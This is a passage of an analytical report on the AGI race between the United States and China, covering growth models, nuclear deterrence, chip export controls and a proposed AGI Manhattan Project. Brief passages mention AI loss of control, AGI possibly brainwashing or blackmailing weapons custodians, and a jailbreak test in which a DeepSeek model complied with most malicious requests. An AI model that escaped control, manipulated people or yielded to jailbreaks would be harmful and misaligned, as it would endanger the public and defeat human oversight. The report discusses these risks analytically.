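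Other economists have done similar calculations with different numbers. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula, as the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains, and estimated about 0.7 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, compared with his estimate of less than 0.1. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) estimates a gain of about 20 per cent over a decade, or 1.8 per cent a year. It multiplies the share of tasks that AI can automate (19.9 per cent) by an average productivity gain of 175.1 per cent and by labour's 57 per cent share of costs. This assumes that automating all those tasks is profitable, which Acemoglu doubts.

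These estimates cover only the tasks that language models can do or soon will, so none of them describes AGI. Acemoglu may be right about the next decade of ordinary AI and still tell us little about what a state would gain from AGI. RAND has simulated something closer to AGI, an economy of autonomous agents between 2025 and 2045, and found that growth could be 3.8 percentage points faster.

### Adoption and the rise of great powers

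A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60 per cent. But AI has not yet had much effect on most companies' profits. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) found that 37 per cent of surveyed companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

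In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect this gap between capability and effect to persist. They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will determine how fast its effects arrive. Acemoglu's essay gives the older example of Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program that already recognised speech with 95 per cent accuracy in 1997. Consumers got almost nothing from it for the next two decades because of company takeovers, a poor fit with the market and compatibility problems.

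The political scientist Jeffrey Ding believes that adoption of this kind decides which great powers rise. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, that are useful across a whole economy, and challenges the common view that a country gets ahead by dominating the newest industries. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but it was the United States that overtook Britain, by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and some kinds of chip, but computers spread more widely through the American economy, and Japan never overtook the United States. Ding stresses education that produces large numbers of competent engineers rather than a few brilliant inventors.

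If he is right, the country that builds AGI first may gain less than the one that uses it best. The American think tank CFR also expects that the leaders in frontier AI will not necessarily benefit most, because labour markets, finance and social readiness matter just as much.

One objection to Ding's argument is that AGI might do much of the work of spreading itself. The technologies in Ding's cases took people decades to learn to use. AGI could study a firm's records, write the software the firm needs and train its staff, or do the work itself as a remote employee would. It could also stand in for the engineers whose scarcity slows diffusion. The objection is persuasive for office work already done on computers, but less so where adoption requires a new factory, a change in the law or the agreement of people who expect to lose by it. If AGI does make adoption easy, it would also do so for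 any rival with a comparable system.

### How long a lead would have to be

Two hypothetical economies of equal size illustrate what these growth rates mean for a race. Both grow at 2 per cent a year until one gains AGI and speeds up, while the other continues at 2 per cent.

| Leader's growth with AGI | Lead after six months | Lead after two years | Time to become twice as large | Time to become ten times as large |
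|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent a year | 4 per cent | 16 per cent | 9 years | 30 years |
| 30 per cent a year | 13 per cent | 62 per cent | 3 years | 9 to 10 years |

If the second country then gets AGI and grows just as fast, the gap stays the same. A six-month head start would leave the winner 4 or 13 per cent richer, which is too little to let it dominate other countries. It would become twice as rich only if its economy doubled twice a year, the most extreme of Aschenbrenner's possibilities. A short lead is therefore decisive only if growth is far faster than the 30 per cent in the table. At more moderate rates, the rival would have to remain without AGI for many years for the lead to become decisive.

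A short lead could also matter more if growth kept accelerating after both sides had AGI. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* gives this as one of its two arguments that a leader might dominate without using force. If the rival follows the same path six months behind, the gap is roughly half a year of the leader's current growth, so it widens as growth speeds up. The post sets aside whether other countries would step in to stop this.

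Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study, examines when an early lead fades and when it compounds. In its model of two rival economies, better AI gets wider use, and wider use produces experience that improves the AI. Copying by the rival and saturated markets pull the other way. When hardware is plentiful and AI does not improve itself, the gap widens if

β × ρ > λx × λz.

β is how strongly use improves the technology, and ρ is how strongly better technology expands use. The two λ terms are the rates at which the leads in technology and in use would otherwise fade. If both leads fade by 20 per cent a year, the right-hand side is 0.04, so the leader keeps pulling away as long as β and ρ each exceed 0.2.

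Sytsma ran thousands of simulations in which the leader had a head start of 3 to 24 months. The rival caught up in about a fifth of them, regardless of the length of the head start. The leader became a hundred times richer than the rival within 20 years in 39 to 62 per cent of them, depending mostly on the length of the head start. That requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster.

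These shares are not probabilities, because Sytsma had no data for several key inputs and drew them from deliberately wide ranges. One input determines whether a lead in technology is self-reinforcing, and the range he chose, from −0.30 to 0.50, made it so in more than 60 per cent of cases. Leads were self-reinforcing in 96 per cent of the runs that ended in a hundredfold gap. Sytsma also assumes that AGI can replace human labour perfectly and stays under control. The model's useful result is that the feedback matters more than the initial head start.

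### Five routes from AGI to power

Growth is only the first of five mechanisms by which AGI could shift power between the United States and China, according to Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, 2026). The report supposes that AGI exists or is imminent. Stokes calls the exercise "informed speculation", which fairly describes any work on the subject.

The second mechanism is influence over the world's information. If people everywhere asked one country's AI their questions, its government might be able to influence what they believe. But it would struggle to keep that influence to itself. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects AGI to help individuals and small groups run more effective propaganda campaigns, which could weaken the leading state along with everyone else.

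The third mechanism is new military capabilities. The last two of the five could leave the winner of a race worse off. The fourth is large-scale misalignment or loss of control, which could take power away from the state that built the system as well as from its rivals. The fifth is the political aftermath. A government that automates millions of jobs might become richer but face a hostile public, and Stokes advises Washington to prepare programmes to cushion the effects on society.

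Stokes also argues that AGI would not automatically turn into dominance. A state would have to apply it to particular tasks, and AGI would have to do those tasks better or more cheaply than the alternatives. For example, an AGI might design an excellent missile that costs ten times as much as one that already does the job. Stokes concludes that the conversion could sometimes prove unworkable.

AI could have military effects quickly even if it raises economic growth slowly. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI but could speed up its risks, because breaking one link can do great damage. A system that was superhuman only at software engineering would add little to GDP, but someone could use it to hack the financial system.

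### Whether AGI could defeat nuclear deterrence

The boldest military claim is that AGI would make a rival's nuclear weapons useless. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Aschenbrenner, who thinks it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", even against nuclear deterrents. To overcome a nuclear deterrent, a state would have to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons before launch, disable them by cyberattack, or shoot down every missile. Fearon doubts that AGI could do any of these reliably.

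A disarming strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same moment. If AGI gave the attacker a 95 per cent chance of sinking each of ten submarines, the chance of sinking all ten would be only about 60 per cent, and a single survivor could destroy several cities. Nobody could rehearse the strike under real conditions, so even an excellent AI could not confidently estimate its chance of success. The defender can make the strike harder by using decoys or moving its forces at random. If submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, the defender could put its missile submarines in large inland lakes, where anti-submarine forces could not reach them.

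Missile defence has similar weaknesses. An attacker can use missiles that change course unpredictably, add enough decoys to overwhelm the sensors, or deliver nuclear weapons by other means. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it fears American missile defences. Fearon notes that smugglers get huge quantities of drugs across borders and asks why small nuclear devices should be any different. He doubts that AGI would detect every smuggling attempt.

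States can defend nuclear command systems against cyberattack by isolating them from outside networks more strictly than they do now, and by protecting the necessary radio links with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. Even a successful attack on communications would probably disrupt them only temporarily, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered.

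Fearon's argument also weakens the case that a state could dominate others through economic growth. The American economy is already far more than a hundred times the size of North Korea's, beyond the benchmark in Sytsma's model, yet the United States can neither invade North Korea safely nor make it give up its nuclear weapons. Before 1945, the stronger side usually won a war between great powers. Fearon compares war between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side that cares more about the outcome can outbid the other by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war.

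AGI could still bring smaller military gains. If China had better targeting first, this might help it disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A state that could penetrate its rival's military networks while keeping its own secure would have a large advantage in conventional war, at least for a while. Fearon does not know whether that is realistic. On balance he expects AGI to favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground under more accurate fire. He also thinks the most important effects may come from using AGI to make a country's arms industry more efficient, which depends on factories and politics as well as clever designs.

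Fearon's case is weakest on timing. Governments need time to build countermeasures, and their speed depends on politics and organisation. If AGI improved much faster than a rival could disperse its submarines or rebuild its command systems, there might be a dangerous interval. Even then, Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, because few leaders would consider it worth the risk. He is more worried about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. He also admits that he has no answer if AGI could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of the weapons. With those exceptions, he makes a strong case against the belief that reaching AGI first would let a country dictate to a nuclear-armed rival. His argument does not apply to countries without nuclear weapons.

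### How long a lead would last

Rendall and colleagues report another doubt, that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Theft similarly erodes the American lead in the AI 2027 scenario. Stokes recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first. China could presumably do the same to the United States.

Rivals can also catch up by imitation, as DeepSeek did within months of OpenAI's first reasoning model. Inventors of older technologies kept their leads for longer. Sytsma starts by assuming that a lead shrinks by about 15 per cent a year, a rate taken from studies of how fast research loses its value. At that rate, a lead halves in roughly four and a half years, which would leave time to exploit it. The leads between AI laboratories have often been much shorter.

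A rival that steals or imitates an AGI still needs the hardware to run it. If two countries have the same AGI but one has ten times as much computing power, that country can run about ten times as many AI workers. One way a lead can outlast copying in Sytsma's model is for the richer side to spend part of its income on more hardware, which brings in more income. Data centres and advanced chips take years to build and are much harder to steal than software.

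## Chip export controls: keeping AGI from China

Most of the computing power behind AI comes from chips that American companies design. In October 2022 the United States banned sales of the most advanced of these chips to China. It has since tightened the ban in some ways and loosened it in others, and officials have defended both as ways to win the AI race.

### Why chips are the point of leverage

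A government that wants to hold back a rival's AI has to control something the rival needs and cannot soon replace. China has plenty of engineers and electricity, so neither would work. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States (Chhabra, 2025). He thought China lagged seriously only in compute, the processing power that AI companies use to train and run their models. He said the best American chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and American companies produced perhaps a hundred times as many. Anthropic is an interested party, but Chhabra cites testimony by Commerce Department officials for these comparisons.

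Very few companies can make advanced chips. Nvidia designs the leading ones, TSMC manufactures most of them in Taiwan, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. China cannot legally buy those machines. It also struggles to mass-produce high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly. McGuire (2025), testifying to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called controls on chipmaking equipment the most decisive leverage the United States has in its technological competition with China. These controls limit the chips China can make for itself in the future, while bans on chip sales limit the computing power it has now.

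Restricting chips would achieve little if better methods could replace them. In January 2025 Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that they cannot. He supposes, for illustration, that a model costing $1 million to train solves 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent and a $100 million model 60 per cent. A method that halves the cost helps everyone who learns of it, so a laboratory with ten times the budget still solves 20 percentage points more. Companies also put any savings into training better models, so efficiency does not reduce their demand for chips. The argument fails if the poorer laboratory keeps finding better methods than the richer one. Anthropic considers that unlikely, because researchers find new methods by running experiments, which also require compute.

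### Four years of changing rules

Trump's first administration started with individual companies and machines. It restricted exports to Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, and pressed the Netherlands to keep ASML's most advanced equipment out of China. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, created by Congress and led by former Google head Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was not prepared for Chinese competition and called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. It also recommended a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and closer ties between the military and commercial AI suppliers. Many of the commissioners were industry insiders, as Transformer notes, and some of that money would have gone to companies like theirs.

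In October 2022 the Biden administration stopped exports to China of the best AI chips and of much of the equipment for making them. Nvidia then sold China the H800, a slower chip that met the limits, until the administration banned that too in October 2023. Much of the argument since then has been about which chips are too advanced to sell to China.

| Nvidia chip | Can American firms sell it to China? |
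|---|---|
| H100 | No, since its release |
| H800 | Yes at first; no since October 2023 |
| H20, weaker for training but good for running models | Blocked in April 2025, allowed again in July 2025 |
| H200, more powerful than the H100 | Case by case since January 2026 |
| Blackwell, the generation after the H200 | No |

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration extended the controls to the rest of the world with its AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have sorted countries into tiers with different licensing requirements for advanced chips and restricted exports of some models' weights. Industry and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, though it did not formally withdraw most of it until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*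 (2026).

Trump's policy on China itself was no steadier. In April 2025 his administration blocked sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and in July it let them resume. That same month, its AI Action Plan called for denying advanced compute to foreign adversaries. In December 2025 Trump went further in loosening controls, announcing that he would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. Feith, a former Trump national security official, told Congress in June 2026 that the government had still not carried out that part of the plan on denying compute to adversaries.

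The H200 sales came with conditions. A laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and exports could not exceed half the number sold there, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). The chips also had to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan, which let the government collect a 25 per cent tariff.

Few H200 chips reached China at first. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). But The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said he had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

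The arrangement broke down in November. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for H200 sales for months, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, provides computing power to Chinese firms, and American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. A week later Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping H200s to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion worth of chips of that generation in the previous quarter and that its interim head gave no reason for stopping.

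The Commerce Department had meanwhile moved to close a larger gap. American law covered the sale of chips but not their rental, so a Chinese company could train its models on banned chips in a data centre in Malaysia, for example. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese-owned companies with a significant amount of compute. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its calculations. That is about 760 H200s, based on Nvidia's published speeds, and far fewer than a company needs to train a leading model. The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

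The government was divided over this. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, unusually announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written its rule. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had just accused Commerce of acting too late against Megaspeed. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that Trump suggested the commerce secretary might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. If so, trade diplomacy took priority over the AI race.

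On the day the rule took effect, Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping held their third meeting of the year, in Shenzhen. They did not resolve the dispute over chips, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

Congress wants to take some of these decisions away from the president. Three bills would let it review licences for advanced chips, have the Commerce Department track where chips go, and press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking equipment. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported that Beijing denounced the bills in July. On 8 December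 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes three chip measures. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, expected a House vote within days.

### What part AGI played

Officials have defended the controls in public mainly on military grounds. When the Commerce Department announced the October 2022 rules, it said China was using advanced computing to modernise its armed forces and monitor its own citizens. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, warned Congress in January 2026 that H200 sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation. Mulvenon (2025), an intelligence specialist at the firm Pamir Consulting, also focused on the Chinese army's use of AI in his testimony on the controls. These arguments do not depend on AGI, because if chips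 help an army pick targets or coordinate drones, there is a case for withholding them even if AI never reaches the human level.

Accounts of what officials thought in private give AGI a larger role. According to Transformer, fear that another country would reach AGI first partly drove the Biden administration's policy. It cites a WIRED report that traced the 2022 controls to a few people who had overlapped at CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, and the White House science office. They included Jason Matheny, who had worked at Oxford on risks to humanity's survival and then for the 2021 commission, and Chhabra, who is now at Anthropic. In January 2025, Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation they had with Biden's top advisers came back to China, and that the administration had calculated its every move to stop China from "beating us to the AI punch".

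This evidence that AGI motivated the original controls is thin. They came out a month before ChatGPT, and Transformer itself says AGI became fashionable in Washington after ChatGPT's release. Matheny's earlier work shows that he had thought about the dangers of advanced AI, but not that this was why he supported the rules. The Axios quotation is reporters' summary of unnamed officials' views, and it refers to AI, which could mean anything from drone software to AGI. AGI is a more plausible motive for later controls, especially the January 2025 attempt to ration chips worldwide.

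The two motives call for somewhat different rules. A government worried only about weapons could try to keep chips from the Chinese army and its suppliers, while one worried about AGI has to limit the compute of ordinary companies such as Alibaba, which might build it. American controls do cover ordinary companies, but this is consistent with either motive, because China has a policy of passing civilian technology to its armed forces. BIS described the November 2026 rule as protecting "super intelligence" chips, but this does not show that the motive was AGI, because Trump had by then made "super intelligence" the government's name for all AI.

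Among former officials, Chhabra comes closest to giving AGI as the reason for the controls. He told the Senate in December 2025 that "powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration" and that the country leading in AI would shape the century. He also faulted the Biden administration, in which he had served, for not acting decisively or quickly enough. But he was speaking three years after the first controls, on behalf of a company that wanted stricter ones.

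### Amodei's case for a lead

Dario Amodei has made the AGI argument for the controls more fully than any serving official. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed an "entente" strategy, which he credited to a draft from RAND. As Transformer summarises it, a group of allied countries would build up AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share in AI's economic benefits if they became liberal democracies, and confront them with a superior AI-equipped military if they did not. The strategy depends heavily on the allies' lead in AI, which would have to last long enough for them to strike such bargains. China and Russia would also have good reason to refuse, given James Fearon's argument about nuclear deterrence.

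In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones at what seemed a tiny cost. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 per cent, and some people concluded that the export controls had failed. Amodei replied that DeepSeek's costs were roughly what he would have expected. The cost of training a model of given quality was already falling about fourfold a year, and he judged the model underlying R1 to be about twofold behind the American frontier, so a model that cost an eighth as much as a year-old American one would be on trend. He thought DeepSeek's engineers were very talented, but they also reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion. He guessed that the major American laboratories had only two to three times as many.

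Amodei wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected several American companies to have that many chips. If China could get them too, the world would be "bipolar", and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and industry into military uses. If it could not, only America and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time, and they might use it to build better AI and make their lead last. Amodei said he wanted to deny China military dominance, not the benefits of AI in medicine or science.

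He also argues that smuggling gets harder as it grows. A few tens of thousands of chips can slip through because smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade, but hiding $10 billion is hard, and $100 billion is harder still. But Chinese companies had other ways around the ban. They could rent chips abroad, and in 2026 they could buy H200s openly. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, and *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company could buy up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. If all ten had the same allowance, they could have bought up to a million chips between them.

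Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) updates the argument with two scenarios. In one, Washington closes the loopholes in the controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028. In the other, Washington does nothing or loosens the controls, and China stays only a few months behind. China then puts AI to use faster than America does and sells cheap models and data centres to much of the world. In both scenarios, Anthropic expects transformative AI, which it calls a "country of geniuses", to have arrived by 2028.

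The paper relies heavily on an analysis of the two main chipmakers' plans, which found that Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much total processing performance as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. For the ratio to halve like this, Nvidia would have to quadruple its output if Huawei doubled its own. Anthropic also cites a study that found America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions. Both figures are projections, and the second assumes the policy that Anthropic is arguing for. The first leaves out other Chinese chipmakers, but also the chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves.

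Anthropic warns that the word "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line, though it also writes of a "race for compute". Its recommendations still depend on something close to the race argument. It believes 2026 may be the best chance to "lock in" a lead and that the chance may not last, which makes sense only if an early lead is worth much more than a late one.

It also offers a safety argument. If Chinese laboratories are close behind, American companies will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. Anthropic adds that Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions. Of the 13 leading ones, only 3 had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test using a common jailbreaking technique, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models.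 This evidence supports keeping dangerous systems from careless developers, but it does not show that American companies would use a longer lead to improve safety.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the export controls. Chinese laboratories sell cheaper rivals to its products, and the controls limit how good those rivals can get and how many customers they can serve. Without them, Chinese buyers would also compete with Anthropic for Nvidia's chips. But Anthropic also gave up some sales for the policy it recommends when, in September 2025, it stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by Chinese firms.

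### Selling chips to win the same race

David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, draws the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. Transformer quotes him as saying that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack" of chips, software and models, rather than on China's. His colleague Sriram Krishnan dismisses the idea that AGI is imminent, and if it isn't, a temporary chip shortage in China is less useful to the United States.

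Developers who build on Nvidia's chips write software for them, which makes switching suppliers costly. Their purchases pay for Nvidia's research and leave Huawei with fewer customers. If America refuses to sell, Huawei gets the Chinese market to itself and can use the proceeds to compete abroad. Sacks therefore thinks it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China a stronger reason to make its own. Huang made the same case to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026, saying that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

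In November 2025 Huang told the Financial Times that China would win the AI race, then revised this to say that China was "nanoseconds behind". If China is nearly level, withholding chips gains America little. In testimony to Congress, the think tank FDD (2026) rejected this premise, arguing that China's inability to buy advanced chips or make them at scale is the main thing keeping it from overtaking the United States.

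Chhabra accepts the goal of spreading American technology, but by that he means American models running on American chips in American data centres. A Chinese model running on Nvidia chips is only partly American, and the model may be the more useful part. He also doubts that Beijing would let its companies become dependent on American chips. He argues that it would buy them only until it could replace them, and would meanwhile use them to win customers for Chinese AI. Sacks's argument on this point assumes that the Chinese government will let the market decide, which neither he nor Nvidia can guarantee.

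Nvidia has a clear financial interest in export policy. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November 2026 rule could cut the company's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. Nvidia also gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, as several other technology companies did. Sacks has invested in Meta, Amazon and xAI, which build AI and buy chips in vast numbers, and Krishnan was a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. These ties do not clearly give the two men a reason to favour selling to China, since American buyers of scarce chips would gain from keeping Chinese buyers out. The government also had a financial stake in the H200 sales through its 25 per cent tariff.

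Officials can thus cite the goal of beating China to justify either withholding chips or selling them. Anthropic thinks the contest will be decided by who has the best models within a few years, so it sees every chip that goes to China as shrinking America's lead. Sacks and Nvidia focus on market share over decades, so they see every chip that Huawei sells as a loss.

### What the controls have done so far

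Chinese models remain behind American ones, but not by much. In January 2025 Amodei wrote that DeepSeek's model was close to American models 7 to 10 months older. In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months" and called such estimates uncertain. In August the AI Futures Project thought its scenario's estimate that China trailed by about six months still looked reasonable. These are different judgements about different models, so they cannot show whether the gap has narrowed. They give no sign that it has grown much, even though Anthropic believes the gap in compute is widening.

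One explanation is that Chinese laboratories have had more American compute than the ban suggests. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips to China. The alleged scheme was larger than the $1 billion Amodei thought a smuggler could hide, but the authorities discovered it. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on banned chips in Southeast Asia, a practice the law allowed until November 2026. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, but it does not describe the signs.

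Chinese laboratories also learn from American models directly. In distillation, a developer collects a model's answers to many questions and trains its own model to imitate them. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this, and OpenAI and Google have complained of the same thing. Chip controls cannot stop it, although imitating a model still takes compute. The American companies have good reason to stress theft, since it protects their claim to be the real innovators, but an article in Chinese state-owned media also described distillation as a "back door" on which the country's laboratories depend.

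The third possibility, and the least comfortable for supporters of the controls, is that following takes fewer resources than leading because the leader's results show which approaches are worth trying. If so, a follower with a tenth of the compute might stay within months of the leader indefinitely, and the controls would do little more than keep it from overtaking.

Chinese executives say the controls hurt. Leading Chinese laboratories name a shortage of compute as a chief obstacle, and some of their executives worry about falling further behind. One executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge", and dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's move to its own chips. These admissions are useful evidence because Chinese companies would normally prefer to sound confident, although an executive who wants Washington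 to sell more chips might exaggerate the shortage.

The Chinese government has nonetheless turned many chips away. By November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne. Several big internet companies had each received only about 10,000. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better American hardware.

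This refusal weakens the argument for selling, because Nvidia cannot make China dependent on chips that Beijing will not let in. It also poses a problem for Anthropic, because a government that expected AGI within a year or two, and thought it decisive, would be unlikely to leave 600,000 powerful chips in a warehouse to help its domestic manufacturers. Beijing may have been less worried about the delay because Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad.

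### What would show that they worked or backfired

The controls can fail by not slowing Chinese AI, or by slowing it for a while and leaving China with a chip industry it would not otherwise have had. Evidence on the first possibility comes from the AI models China develops, and evidence on the second comes from its chip factories.

A widening gap between American and Chinese models would be weak evidence on its own that the controls had worked, because American laboratories might pull ahead anyway as AI speeds up their research. Comparing Chinese companies with one another would be more informative. If companies with many Nvidia chips consistently built better models than equally skilled teams that had to use Huawei's, the shortage would be the likely reason. If both groups did equally well, chips would matter less than either camp believes.

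Huawei's output is the clearest indicator of whether the controls have backfired. Sacks's warning will look justified if Huawei produces more than the predicted 2 per cent of Nvidia's computing power in 2027 and starts winning large orders outside China, while Anthropic's will if Huawei stays near that level. Even rapid growth would not prove that the controls caused it, because Beijing was already funding chipmaking before 2022 through its Made in China 2025 programme and a national investment fund. Proof would require knowing how fast Chinese chipmakers would have advanced without the controls, which nobody can observe directly.

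The November 2026 rule may be a better test of the controls than anything before it, because it removes a large and previously legal source of compute all at once. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. If the government enforces the rule and the controls matter as much as Anthropic believes, Chinese models that begin training after that date should fall noticeably further behind. They might still keep up by distilling American models, or because Beijing lets in the chips in Hong Kong.

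## The proposal for a government Manhattan Project to build AGI

Washington uses export controls to slow China down. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) proposed that the government also speed up American development by funding a crash programme to build AGI. The commission, a bipartisan panel that Congress created in 2000 to advise it on China, wanted something like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs in about three years during the Second World War. Congress has not funded such a programme, but officials still compare AI projects to the bomb.

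### What the commission asked for

AGI came first among the 32 recommendations in the commission's annual report, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The commission asked for a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Under its proposal, Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and would provide the money. The defence secretary would give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest priority in the system that puts urgent defence orders ahead of a supplier's other business.

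In Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, explained what the rating would mean. The government would be first in line for every AI chip Nvidia sold, and for computing time, AI models, training data and electrical transformers. It could not seize private property, but Ball thought this would still come close to government command over any resource officials considered necessary, and might cost hundreds of billions of dollars over a few years.

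The commission set no budget or deadline and proposed no one to run the programme. Its definition of AGI was also unclear, so Congress would have had no clear way to tell when the programme had succeeded. AGI would at least match human abilities in every cognitive domain, and it would also surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task". (Ball and MeriTalk quote the report as saying "usurp"; Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a later paper for the commission, gives "surpass".) A system that equalled but did not beat the best human mathematicians would meet only the first half of this definition.

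### Where the idea came from

Talk of an AGI Manhattan Project goes back to at least 2017, when Sam Altman reportedly warned American intelligence officials that China had started one. Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, adds that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project. The story became public nine years after the meetings and does not show whether Altman believed the claim.

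The American version of the idea reached a wide audience in June 2024 through Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because it would not leave superintelligence to a start-up. He thought the companies might work for the state as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with it, without being nationalised outright. He argued that such a project was the only safe course, since private laboratories could not protect their work from Chinese spies and a lead of months would leave little time to make the technology safe.

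The commission's plan was closer to this partnership than to the original Manhattan Project, which the Army ran. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) names both Aschenbrenner and the commission in its account of how the idea spread, and says people in Silicon Valley had discussed it for years before he wrote about it.

Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund, Situational Awareness LP, soon after publishing the essays. Transformer reports that it is said to manage over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. His essays had called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and power supply to beat China, so the fund would profit if governments and companies followed his advice. But someone who truly expected AGI by 2027 would probably make the same investments.

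Jacob Helberg, the commissioner who defended the proposal most prominently, also had ties to the industry. He advised the head of Palantir, which supplies AI software to armed forces and was already a Pentagon contractor. He later became a senior official in Trump's State Department.

### The missing evidence about China

Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", but the commission's report contained nothing to support this. Its almost 800 pages discussed AI competition with China in detail but mentioned AGI only in the recommendation to race to build it. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed this out on the day the report appeared. Ball noticed the same gap and suspected that some of the authors had added the proposal late to test public reaction.

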